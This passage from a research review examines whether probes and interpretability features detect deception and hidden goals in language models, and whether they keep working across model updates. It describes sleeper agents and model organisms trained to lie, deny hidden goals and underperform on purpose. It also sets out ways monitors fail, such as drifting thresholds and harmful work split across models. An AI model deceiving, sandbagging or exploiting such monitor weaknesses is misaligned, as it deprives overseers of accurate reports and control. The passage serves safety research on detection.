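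In such cases researchers can replace the question with more precise ones. Chalmers expects that words like "belief" cover several different notions, so some disputes about whether a model really believes something are partly about words. He suggests defining broader notions of model and goal that apply even to a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and aims at another. Smith and colleagues mention measuring how a model's behaviour changes as the signs that it is being tested become more obvious, which doesn't require deciding what it believes. A model that follows the rules only when those signs are obvious is dangerous whatever its beliefs.

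## How well have internal features tracked deception and hidden goals so far?

Most researchers who test whether internal features track deception and hidden goals use probes, not dictionaries of features. It is often unclear what a model believes, so a probe's score measures how well the probe agrees with the researchers' judgement of when the model was lying.

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen lie a higher reading than a randomly chosen honest statement. A perfect probe scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A probe that scores below 0.5 usually gives the honest statement the higher reading. A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm, so researchers often report the share of lies a probe catches when its threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of harmless conversations. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged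 and the share of honest statements not flagged, and guessing gives 0.5.

A probe reads the raw activations, including anything a dictionary would leave in its error term. Even a perfect probe would therefore support a claim about the network's full activity at certain layers, which is weaker than the same claim about its named features.

### Lying on instruction

In an early success, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2024 that simple probes could catch "sleeper agents", models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appears in the prompt. Smith and colleagues question whether such a model is deceiving anyone, since it may only be carrying out a conditioned reflex. If so, the probes found a sign of that reflex in the activity of those particular models, and a model that lies strategically might not show the same sign.

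Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues aimed at strategic deception in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They paired statements with instructions to be honest or to deceive, and trained a probe v on one layer to tell the two conditions apart. To score a new response of T tokens, one averages the probe's reading over the whole response:

score = (v·h₁ + v·h₂ + … + v·h_T) / T

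where hₜ is the list of activations at token t. The tests included the insider-trading scenario, and the probe reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so the probe may still rank responses as well as first reported.

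The result supports a link at the narrowest scope, between activity in one layer of a model and lies that an instruction or a scenario had set up. Cooney and colleagues looked for such links in 31 open models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, using trivia questions that each model answered correctly when nothing pushed it to lie. All four of their detectors, two of which were probes, tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Instructed lies seem to leave a readable trace in many existing models, but the trace could differ between models because each had its own probe.

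### Other kinds of lies

Models may also lie without being told to. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench, a test collection that sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by the subject of the belief it contradicts. In one set, a user asks a biology question and says that the right answer will help to build a weapon, which gives the model a reason to answer wrongly. According to Cooney and colleagues, existing detectors performed close to chance in many of the settings. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) adds that they did particularly badly when the lie could not be inferred from the transcript.

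*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) measured how well probes trained on one set of lies in a Llama model detect lies in other sets. Probes trained on a single set and tested on six had an average AUROC of 0.732. This means that, on average, a probe would rate a random honest statement as more deceptive than a random lie about 27% of the time.

This counts against the idea that one direction in the model marks every lie. The model's internal activity could still determine whether it is lying, since different kinds of lies could show up along different directions.

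Some probes also fail because of their training examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied Google's Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, where standard probes seemed to do worse as the models grew. When Kumar added training examples in a wider range of writing styles, the average AUROC on styles the probes hadn't seen reached about 0.98 for both the 4-billion and 27-billion models. The activations of both models already contained the information needed to detect deception, but the earlier probes had learned too narrow a version of it.

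### Models trained to keep a secret

For safety, the more important case is a model that acquired a hidden goal in training and denies having it. Researchers deliberately build such models, called model organisms. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 new model organisms, with 7 kinds of hidden behaviour, from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models that write out their reasoning. One kind assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly at mathematics when the question is in English. The secret appears in the written reasoning, and the team also checked whether a model's hidden belief affected other tasks. Asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery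 into French, a model with the first secret chose the feminine "je suis allée". In tests of this kind, the gender models acted on the belief 78% of the time when built on the newer Qwen and 60% when built on the older one.

The detectors, which had learned from instructed lies, did much worse on these models:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained secrets | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained secrets |
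|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier on answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's AUROC fell much less than its balanced accuracy, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the model. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the type of lie, Cooney and colleagues also gave the original models a prompt describing the gender secret. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on these prompted models, so fine-tuning probably weakened the signal it relied on. The Goldowsky-Dill type of probe did little better than chance even on the prompted models, which suggests that it doesn't transfer to this type of lie.

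Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support claims like "this model does not believe it has goal G, with 95% probability", though the detectors may help as one tool among several. Their conclusion concerns what researchers could read from activity in single layers of a few closely related models.

Four months later, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got much better results on seven of the same organisms and one of their own. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, most of them artificial, in which the final answer either contradicts something earlier in the conversation or doesn't. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers at every token of the last exchange. They then asked each organism whether it had a particular hidden goal, which in some cases it did, so that its denial was a lie, and in others it didn't.

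This probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender organisms, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at mathematics. Some of the improvement over the earlier study may come from the choice of test cases, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had flagged and honest denials that it had not flagged.

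In the most telling comparison, two model organisms deny having the same goal, but only one of them has it. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, yet the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The two networks differ in both honesty and activity, so they are the opposite of a matched pair. Some difference in activity was inevitable because the networks have different weights, but it is surprising that the difference fits a pattern the probe had learned mostly from unrelated falsehoods. This is good evidence of a regularity in full activity across related models. It can't establish that every pair of networks that differ in honesty would differ in this way, and the probe combines thousands of numbers that nobody has named.

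The eighth organism shows the difference between lying now and having a deceptive disposition. When the system prompt says that the user is a business customer, the model steers users who ask about renting computer chips towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and denies doing so. With free users it behaves like the original model. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers at a 2% false-alarm rate. When free users asked the same question, the model gave the same denial, but the probe flagged only 2% of these answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may "believe" that it has no hidden goal. The weights were the same in both settings, so the standing disposition was too. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have seen no sign of the goal in the probe's readings, even though the probe may have been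 working correctly.

Hollinsworth and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the mathematics organism, which may not have believed it had the goal when they asked. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the organism deliberately underperforming.

### Comparisons with reading the text

If a person or another model could detect a lie just as well from the transcript, a probe may be detecting only what the text already reveals. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe earlier comparisons of probes with text-only monitors as mixed. They list *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, by Parrack and colleagues (2025), among the studies in which probes did at least as well. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' own tests on agents secretly pursuing a second task, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor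 that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. The gap is small, but the probe took far less compute to run.

They also compared the probe with asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and reading only the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". Across the eight organisms, this method had a median AUROC of 0.913, slightly higher than the probe's 0.908. So the model's output probabilities contained the information needed to catch most of these lies, even when the answer it actually gave was false. The probe did better than this method on some smaller models in another test, in which a hint led models to abandon answers they had consistently given before.

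Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on lies that no researcher had planted, the false answers that models developed in China often give to politically sensitive questions. Another model judged the answers, and the researchers kept only those it rated clearly truthful or clearly false. All four probe designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Each result again concerns the full activity of one model, and the probes target statements the model believes to be false, which is a narrower category than deception.

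Sometimes the probe reads the activations of a different model from the one that deceived. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on that second model's activations. A probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. This shows that a second model's activations can reflect signs of falsification in the text it processes, but it doesn't show which features were active in Gemini.

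The same experiment shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still be a weak monitor. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified runs, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs contain falsified reports and that these rates apply to whole runs. The probe would then catch about 57 falsified runs and flag 198 honest ones at the 2% rate, or catch about 19 and flag 99 at the 1% rate.

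### Looking for an unknown goal

Researchers have to choose what a probe will detect. In an audit, investigators don't know what the model is hiding, so a dictionary of named features should be more useful than a probe because they can browse it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an audit as a game in which teams looked for an objective that others had planted in a model.

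In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. They trained the models not to confess. The investigator was a language model that could chat with its target and use one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internal activity. It had another model write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text. Tools that read or change internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets, but sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers had also reported weak results for sparse autoencoders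 on practical tasks in 2025.

We can't infer from the poor results of sparse autoencoders whether the hidden behaviours supervene on features. Sheshadri and colleagues gave the investigator the strongest features from one layer on 50 general-purpose prompts, so features for a rarely triggered behaviour may never have appeared. Even when a tool produced useful evidence, the investigator sometimes didn't use it, lost it among irrelevant results, or didn't turn it into a hypothesis. The experiment is mainly evidence about how feasible it is to find hidden behaviours using features sampled from models with a common origin.

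Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview used named features more directly. The episodes in its system card are evidence about the activity of such features in early versions of one model. But the researchers chose which features to watch and already had suspicious transcripts, so we can't use the episodes to estimate how often deception occurs without these features being active.

### Perfect scores and failed probes

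If a probe classifies 1,000 independent test cases correctly, its true error rate on inputs of the same kind is probably below 0.3%, since a higher rate would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. This is strong evidence of a regularity in the model being probed, but it doesn't limit the error rate on other kinds of input or show that the probe *must* remain accurate.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) gives a clear example in a simple game. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, either 0 or 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and give a rival the opposite answer.

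| User | True bit | Answer the game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

If one trains a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies, it may learn to read the truth or the required answer, because the two are always the same there. With rivals they are always opposite. The same probe's two AUROCs on rival conversations must therefore satisfy

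AUROC for the true bit = 1 − AUROC for the required answer

Jayabahu trained two probes for Llama 3.1 8B, one on the system prompt being tested and one on a reference prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.986 for the true bit and the other had 0.080. A researcher could not have predicted from the tests with allies which probe would keep tracking the truth.

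The game also shows why a failed probe isn't evidence that a model has learned to hide or erase the truth. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals on every test. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit, while a second probe, trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

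The second probe had about twice as many examples, including correctly labelled ones from rivals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the first probe's failure. The bit was also in the prompt, and the second probe may have been reading a stored copy of it. The second probe's success therefore shows that the activity still distinguished the bit's two values, but not that the model used this information when it lied.

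A probe can fail because the training examples were ambiguous or too narrow, the pattern isn't a single direction, the threshold is wrong, or the model didn't believe what the researchers assumed it did. Repeated failures by varied and well-trained probes would be more worrying, but they still wouldn't refute the claim that safety-relevant properties supervene on the model's activity.

### Reading a feature and changing it

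Probes only observe. Joshi and colleagues separate three questions, which they illustrate with refusal. The first is whether activations h help to predict whether a model will refuse, y:

p(y | h) ≠ p(y)

The second question is whether refusals become more or less common when a researcher sets the activations to some value h̃, written p(y | do(h := h̃)). The third question is about a single past event. For example, would a particular change have made the model refuse a harmful request that it answered? Evidence on one of these questions doesn't settle the next.

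An accurate probe may detect a by-product of deception rather than something that causes it. The probe would still be a useful monitor as long as deception kept producing the by-product.

Intervening on features can rule this out. If turning down a feature makes a model stop lying, and turning down others to the same degree doesn't, the feature probably contributes to the lie. Because features act through their connections, this is evidence about circuits as well as activity. But it covers only the prompts tested, and other features might have been able to produce the same lie.

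Interventions also often fail even when a feature can be read accurately. Joshi and colleagues note that steering along an accurate probe's direction sometimes has no reliable effect on behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator a tool that added an "honesty" direction to the target's activations. The direction was computed from pairs of honest and dishonest responses and distinguished honest examples from dishonest ones, but with the tool, the investigator's success rate at uncovering the target's secret fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

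Researchers could test more directly whether named features fix deception by splitting a model's activations into named features and an error term. They would keep the strength of every feature the same and replace the error term with the one from another input. If an honest answer became a lie, the named features at that layer would not fix whether the model lies. Researchers would have to rule out that the change had only confused the model, since a confused model can say something false without lying. If many such replacements never produced a lie, that would be evidence that the error term contains nothing relevant to lying, at least for that model and for inputs like those tested.

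## Does the link between a feature and a property survive a change of model version?

A feature that indicates deception in one model may not indicate it in the next version. A new version is either the earlier model after further training or compression, or a successor that the developer releases under the same product name.

Some links are fragile even within one model. Yavuz intervened on neurons that could change a model's answer to one two-step question. The interventions still worked on rewordings of that question but had a much weaker effect on other questions. A new version can change how the network processes every input, so tests on the old version are even weaker evidence about the new one.

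Suppose version 1 has a feature that is active when the model hides a result from the user. The link could break in four ways:

- Version 2 has no such feature, perhaps because it hides results by other means.
- Version 2 still represents concealment, but along a different direction, so the old probe reads the wrong one.
- The direction is still there but now stands for something else, such as privacy.
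- The feature still stands for concealment, but training has changed what activates it or what it affects.

These failures need different remedies. For example, retraining a probe can correct for a change in the feature's direction, but it doesn't help if the feature no longer influences the model's answers.

### Features that seem to appear or vanish

To find out whether two versions share a feature, researchers can train one dictionary on both at once. The usual tool is a crosscoder, which gives each entry a single strength on a given text but a separate direction in each model. For a base model and the chat model made from it,

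h_base(x) ≈ b_base + f₁(x)d₁,base + f₂(x)d₂,base + …

h_chat(x) ≈ b_chat + f₁(x)d₁,chat + f₂(x)d₂,chat + …

An entry whose base direction has length zero contributes nothing to the base model's reconstructed activations. Earlier researchers suggested that chat training had created the features these entries represent.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, checked this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The original kind of crosscoder found 3,176 "chat-only" features, but most of them turned out to be present in the base model too. The cause was the penalty that keeps few entries active, which for each entry is

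f(x) × (length of base direction + length of chat direction)

Suppose a concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in both models. One shared entry adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty. Two separate entries, one for each model, also add 1 + 1 = 2, so the penalty does not favor the shared entry. A concept that exists in both models may then appear in the crosscoder as one new feature and one lost feature. When a concept contributes only weakly to the base model, the penalty can also shrink its base direction to zero, which leaves that contribution in the error term.

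Minder and colleagues detected these errors by calculating how much of an entry's chat contribution best fits the base model's activations, then dividing this by the amount that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. They also replaced the length penalty with a rule that keeps only the strongest entries. The new crosscoder produced far fewer false "chat-only" features, and the genuine ones included features for harmful requests and for false statements by the user. About 40% of its chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, so comparing the two versions on plain documents would have missed much of the difference.

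Even the better crosscoder missed much of the difference between the base and chat models. Minder and colleagues tried to turn the base model's activations into the chat model's, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. Across full responses, using all the dictionary's features closed 59% of the gap. Using only the chat model's reconstruction error closed slightly more, so the error contained at least as much information about the change in behaviour as the features did. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different texts.

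In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different companies by reserving part of the feature dictionary for each model. They found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in Qwen3 8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering with the Qwen feature switched censorship on or off. They fixed the reserved share in advance, at 5% in one comparison, so the number of exclusive features doesn't measure how different the models are. In simulations with known features, this design found more of the features exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it usually also mislabeled more shared features as exclusive. Still, the steering results suggest a safety team can't assume that a dictionary made for another model will contain all of a new model's important features.

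### When the direction moves

There is much more evidence about directions that move, because researchers can test for them by freezing a probe and running it on an updated model. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) did this on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B with probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information and refusal. The updates were forms of quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, and LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the model's weights. Each case in the table combines a model, a probe, a layer, an update and a training seed.

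| Update | Cases | AUROC fell by at least 0.05 | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The probes for private information showed a large drop in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for refusal. Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests left the refusal probes fairly stable, but fine-tuning it to remove private information did the most damage to the probes for private information. Changing a behaviour therefore doesn't always disrupt its probe.

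New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. Fine-tuning had usually moved the information to another direction rather than erasing it. Duan could also repair the old probes without labelled examples, by running both versions on the same texts and fitting a map between their activations. The repair succeeded in all 111 damaged cases in a smaller test. However, Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that a repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70. They also describe another study in which similar repairs sometimes made the probe worse.

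In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), probes that researchers kept refitting during fine-tuning rotated by up to about 90 degrees. But the angle alone may not be enough to tell whether an old probe still works. Shire and Kim cite a study by Tsatsos in which the angle between two models' safety directions predicted this poorly.

A probe can also keep ranking texts correctly after a model update while its alarm threshold no longer gives the intended false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced each model with an updated version. In 18 tests on 16 public updates, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in 10 tests and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed these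 changes.

For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve. A threshold that flags 1% of them is about 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new average and flags about 15% of harmless prompts. The AUROC stays the same because the scores of harmful prompts have risen by the same amount. The real changes mostly fit this pattern once Shire and Kim also allowed for a change in spread. In 57 of 63 tests on the newer set of updates, the new average and spread accounted for the change in the false-alarm rate to within a factor of 1.5.

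All these probes were for properties that people can label fairly easily, and none was for strategic deception. Deception probes could be more or less stable. The results show that a probe that is accurate on one model version can fail on the next, even when the information is still there.

### The same direction with a different meaning

It is harder to tell whether a feature's meaning has changed, because researchers infer the meaning from the texts that activate it, and base and chat models normally process different kinds of text.

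*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a partial test. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that spreads well beyond the narrow subject a model was fine-tuned on, such as insecure code. Using a dictionary trained on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers looked for features that could steer the model towards misalignment. The most effective, feature number 10, was most active in the base model on quotations from morally questionable characters. In the chat model, it was active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round safety training), especially those that tell the assistant to take on a different character.

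The researchers called the feature "toxic persona", a label that fits both versions. This is evidence of stability, but the feature's significance may have changed. In a base model, it could help predict what a villain in a story will say next, while in a chat model it could indicate that the assistant is taking on the villain's character. An inspector who had seen only the base model's examples might have labelled the feature "villains' dialogue" and not thought of it as a warning about the assistant.

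*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) follows up this work and ranks features by how much their average strength changes after harmful fine-tuning. It cancels out changes caused only by training on the same subject. The 200 features that rise most are candidate causes of the misalignment, and the 200 that fall most are candidates for steering the model back. The researchers then choose among them by hand, looking for labels such as "manipulative or deceptive language".

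This procedure depends on the labels remaining accurate for the fine-tuned version. If a feature's meaning had changed, researchers could select it for the wrong reason, though steering might expose the mistake. A standard check of the labels wouldn't rule this out, because Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatically generated labels can score well even on random structure. There is still little direct evidence on how often training changes a feature's meaning without changing its direction.

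### The same features with different connections

The clearest example of changed connections comes from a small model, GPT2-medium. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how preference training makes this model less toxic. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two continuations. Here, the worse continuation in each pair was toxic.

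They first looked for neurons that promote toxic words. In the layers they examined, the neurons' combined output for an activation x is

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, where mᵢ = σ(kᵢ·x)

The vector vᵢ is the direction that neuron i adds to the model's activations, and kᵢ determines when the neuron is active. The function σ is roughly zero for negative inputs. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 neurons whose vᵢ lay closest to the direction of a toxicity probe. Many of these vectors promoted insults or obscenities.

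DPO reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Every part of the weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. Many tiny changes in earlier layers combined to add a shift δ to the activations, which made the toxic neurons less active. For example, if a neuron's input weights k and the activations x gave k·x = 2 before training, and k·δ is −2.5, then k·(x + δ) is −0.5 and the neuron contributes almost nothing. The model can still produce toxic text if something activates these neurons again. When Lee and colleagues multiplied seven of the k vectors by ten, the toxicity score rose to 0.458.

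The two versions are close to a matched pair for the dictionary base. A list of toxic directions would be practically the same for both, yet one version is much more toxic. The networks in the toy pairs were untrained, but here an ordinary training method produced the difference. The toxic neurons do respond differently to the same prompts, so the versions don't match in activity. The result counts against the claim that a list of features fixes toxicity, but not against the same claim about activity or circuits.

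Later work found that the toxic neurons explain only part of the improvement. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 and three larger models. In each model before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to the average activity those neurons had after DPO. This produced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small changes across the other neurons, roughly half of which pushed towards toxicity and half away from it.

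Yang and colleagues then sorted the neurons that pushed away from toxicity into four groups, by whether they pointed towards or away from the toxic direction and whether their activity was positive or negative. Changing all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and slightly less in the other two. A safety team that watched only the neurons with toxic labels would have missed most of what made the new version safer, and might likewise miss most of what made another version more dangerous.

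A compressed model can keep a feature but lose the behaviour that used to accompany it. Shire and Kim describe a study in which a frozen probe could still recognise harmful requests in a compressed model, but this didn't guarantee that the model would still refuse them.

### Do models converge on the same features?

A more optimistic view is that capable models tend to represent the world in the same way. Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Huh and colleagues went further in 2024, proposing in their Platonic representation hypothesis that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, a feature that indicates deception in one version should have a counterpart in the next, though perhaps represented by a different direction.

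Jiralerspong and Bricken tested whether their dictionary had correctly matched features in Llama with features in Qwen. They took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to the closer ones. Steering Qwen along the result made it sycophantic in a very similar way. The original direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.38 with any Llama feature, so it wasn't simply a copy of one dictionary entry. The relations between features therefore carried over between two separately trained models, at least well enough to produce this behaviour. They didn't test whether a detector for sycophancy would also carry over.

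If versions differ mainly by a rotation of their activations, researchers can use measurements that a rotation leaves unchanged. For any rotation R,

(Rh)·(Ra) = h·a

so the similarity between a new text's activations h and those of a fixed "anchor" text a stays the same. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) builds probes on anchor-relative coordinates of this general kind, so that they might work in more than one model. Real updates do more than rotate activations, but Shire and Kim report that Bakker and Louizos reduced the loss from several kinds of update with anchored probes.

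Evidence from successive stages of training is mixed. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will do a task correctly. One type, trained after 200,000 steps, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final model. The paper suggests that this type detects an invariant property of the architecture. But another type's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56, so whether a link appears stable may depend on the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also found that probes can lose accuracy after updates, and recommends rechecking them against the model's outputs.

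Models may also converge on similar features because they share so much of their training data and architecture, which is a simpler explanation than a shared grasp of reality. Some of the best-known shared features, such as edge detectors, are close to the best solution for almost any network that processes photographs, so their recurrence doesn't show that networks will represent an intention to mislead in the same way. Researchers are also more likely to notice familiar features than strange ones that appear in only one model.

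Even if two versions of a model had exactly the same features, those features could affect behaviour differently in each. GPT2-medium, for example, kept its toxic vectors while its behaviour changed. Shared features would make it easier to find the counterpart of an old feature in a new version, but researchers would still have to find out what the counterpart does.

### New architectures and scaffolding

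Safety claims based on a model's internals depend on existing tools still finding the relevant features in later systems, and on those features still having the same effects. A change of architecture may stop these tools from working. Duan's frozen probes, for example, require each layer of the old version to correspond to a layer of the new one. Mamba, a type of language model that processes text by updating a running summary, has no explicit attention layers. Ali and colleagues showed in 2024 that its computation is mathematically equivalent to a form of attention, but they still had to adapt the tools made for transformers.

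Changes in scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, memory and sometimes other models, can undermine the assumption about effects. Suppose researchers have validated a probe for long-term plans on a chatbot. A developer then gives the same model a notes file, from which it reads one instruction at a time. The plan may now exist only in the file, and the model may never represent all of it at once.

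A harmful task can also be split across several models. Jones and colleagues reported in 2024 that a person could get vulnerable code by giving the difficult but harmless parts to a strong model and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker one with poorer safeguards. An inspector who examined only the strong model would see harmless work.

Scaffolding doesn't change the model's weights, but it can give the model inputs unlike any on which researchers validated a feature. If the question is whether the whole system deceives, the facts that fix the answer also include facts about the notes file and the other models.

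These changes matter for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, consider systems that secretly and strategically pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They break the risk down as

P(harm from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme, if it can) × P(harm, if it schemes)

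A developer might argue that the middle term is low because evaluations, perhaps including interpretability, would catch a scheming model before deployment. This argument assumes that the alignment properties found in the evaluation persist unchanged through deployment. Otherwise, the developer has no evidence about the model people use.

This assumption could fail after further training, but it could also fail while the weights stay the same. Balesni and colleagues deliberately define scheming broadly enough to include cases where it emerges during deployment from what the model reads. They consider alignment arguments too immature to be the core of a safety case, and use them only to support arguments that the model lacks the ability to scheme or cause harm, or that outside controls would stop it.

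### One rule for every version

Suppose that F(M) contains the chosen facts about the features of version M, and D(M) says whether M is deceptive. A fixed rule R would give the right answer for every version:

D(M) = R(F(M))

When a direction moves between versions and an old probe fails, the failure refutes only the rule that the researchers had fitted. Another rule might still work for both versions, because their features differ. Only a matched pair, two versions with the same features but different properties, rules out every rule based on those features. GPT2-medium before and after DPO comes close to a matched pair, because the two versions differ in toxicity but have nearly the same toxic directions.

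None of these experiments refutes the claim that each version's complete circuits fix its properties. The versions always had different weights, and researchers never showed that any two had the same complete circuits. The experiments also don't give the claim much support, because it would hold whether or not the features moved.

One could also allow a different rule R_M for each model version M. For a standing trait like deceptiveness, this makes the claim that features fix the property trivial. Each version has fixed weights, so R_M could ignore the features and return the right answer for M. The claim is more substantive for the momentary state of deceiving, because R_M must then work on many different inputs to the same model.

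For developers, a more useful possibility is that one rule works for every version after a correction T_M:

D(M) = R(T_M(F(M)))

This is trivial unless researchers can work out T_M without knowing which versions or texts are deceptive. Duan's map between two versions' activations is such a correction for probes that read the state of a single input. Researchers could test the same approach on deception by fitting the map on ordinary texts, then checking the old probe on deceptive texts from the new version. But a map between activations can't show that a feature no longer influences the model's answers.

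### What to check after an update

A safety team can start from an old feature or probe, but it needs new evidence for each way the link might have broken.

| What may have changed | What to check | Why the old result is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm threshold | False alarms on harmless texts, then detection on known bad ones | All the scores may have shifted without changing the AUROC |
| Direction | Whether a newly trained probe does better than the old one | The information may have moved |
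| Meaning | Fresh texts on which the feature is strong, weak and inactive | The old label describes texts given to the old version |
| Connections | Steering experiments and the resulting behaviour | The feature may be accurate but have different effects |
| New features | A dictionary trained on both versions, and its error term | The old dictionary has no entry for them |
| Scaffolding | The whole system, with its tools and memory | Part of the plan may be outside the model |

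The probe's threshold takes the least work to correct. Shire and Kim found that resetting it using stored harmless prompts returned the false-alarm rate to its target in all nine tests in the first part of their study. Resetting the threshold needs no new labels, but it doesn't show how many harmful prompts the probe still catches.

Duan recommends revalidating probes by default after fine-tuning, and found that information available before the update could help predict which probes would fail. Quantization did little damage to the probes' rankings, so revalidation is less urgent when a model has only been quantized. A team should still test the quantized model's behaviour, since a probe can detect harmful requests even if the model doesn't refuse them.

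For deception, the team also needs new examples that it can label with confidence. One source is models that researchers have trained to keep a secret, but models made from the old version have activations like the old version's. To test a probe on the new version, the team would have to retrain such models from the new weights and confirm that they hold the beliefs they deny.
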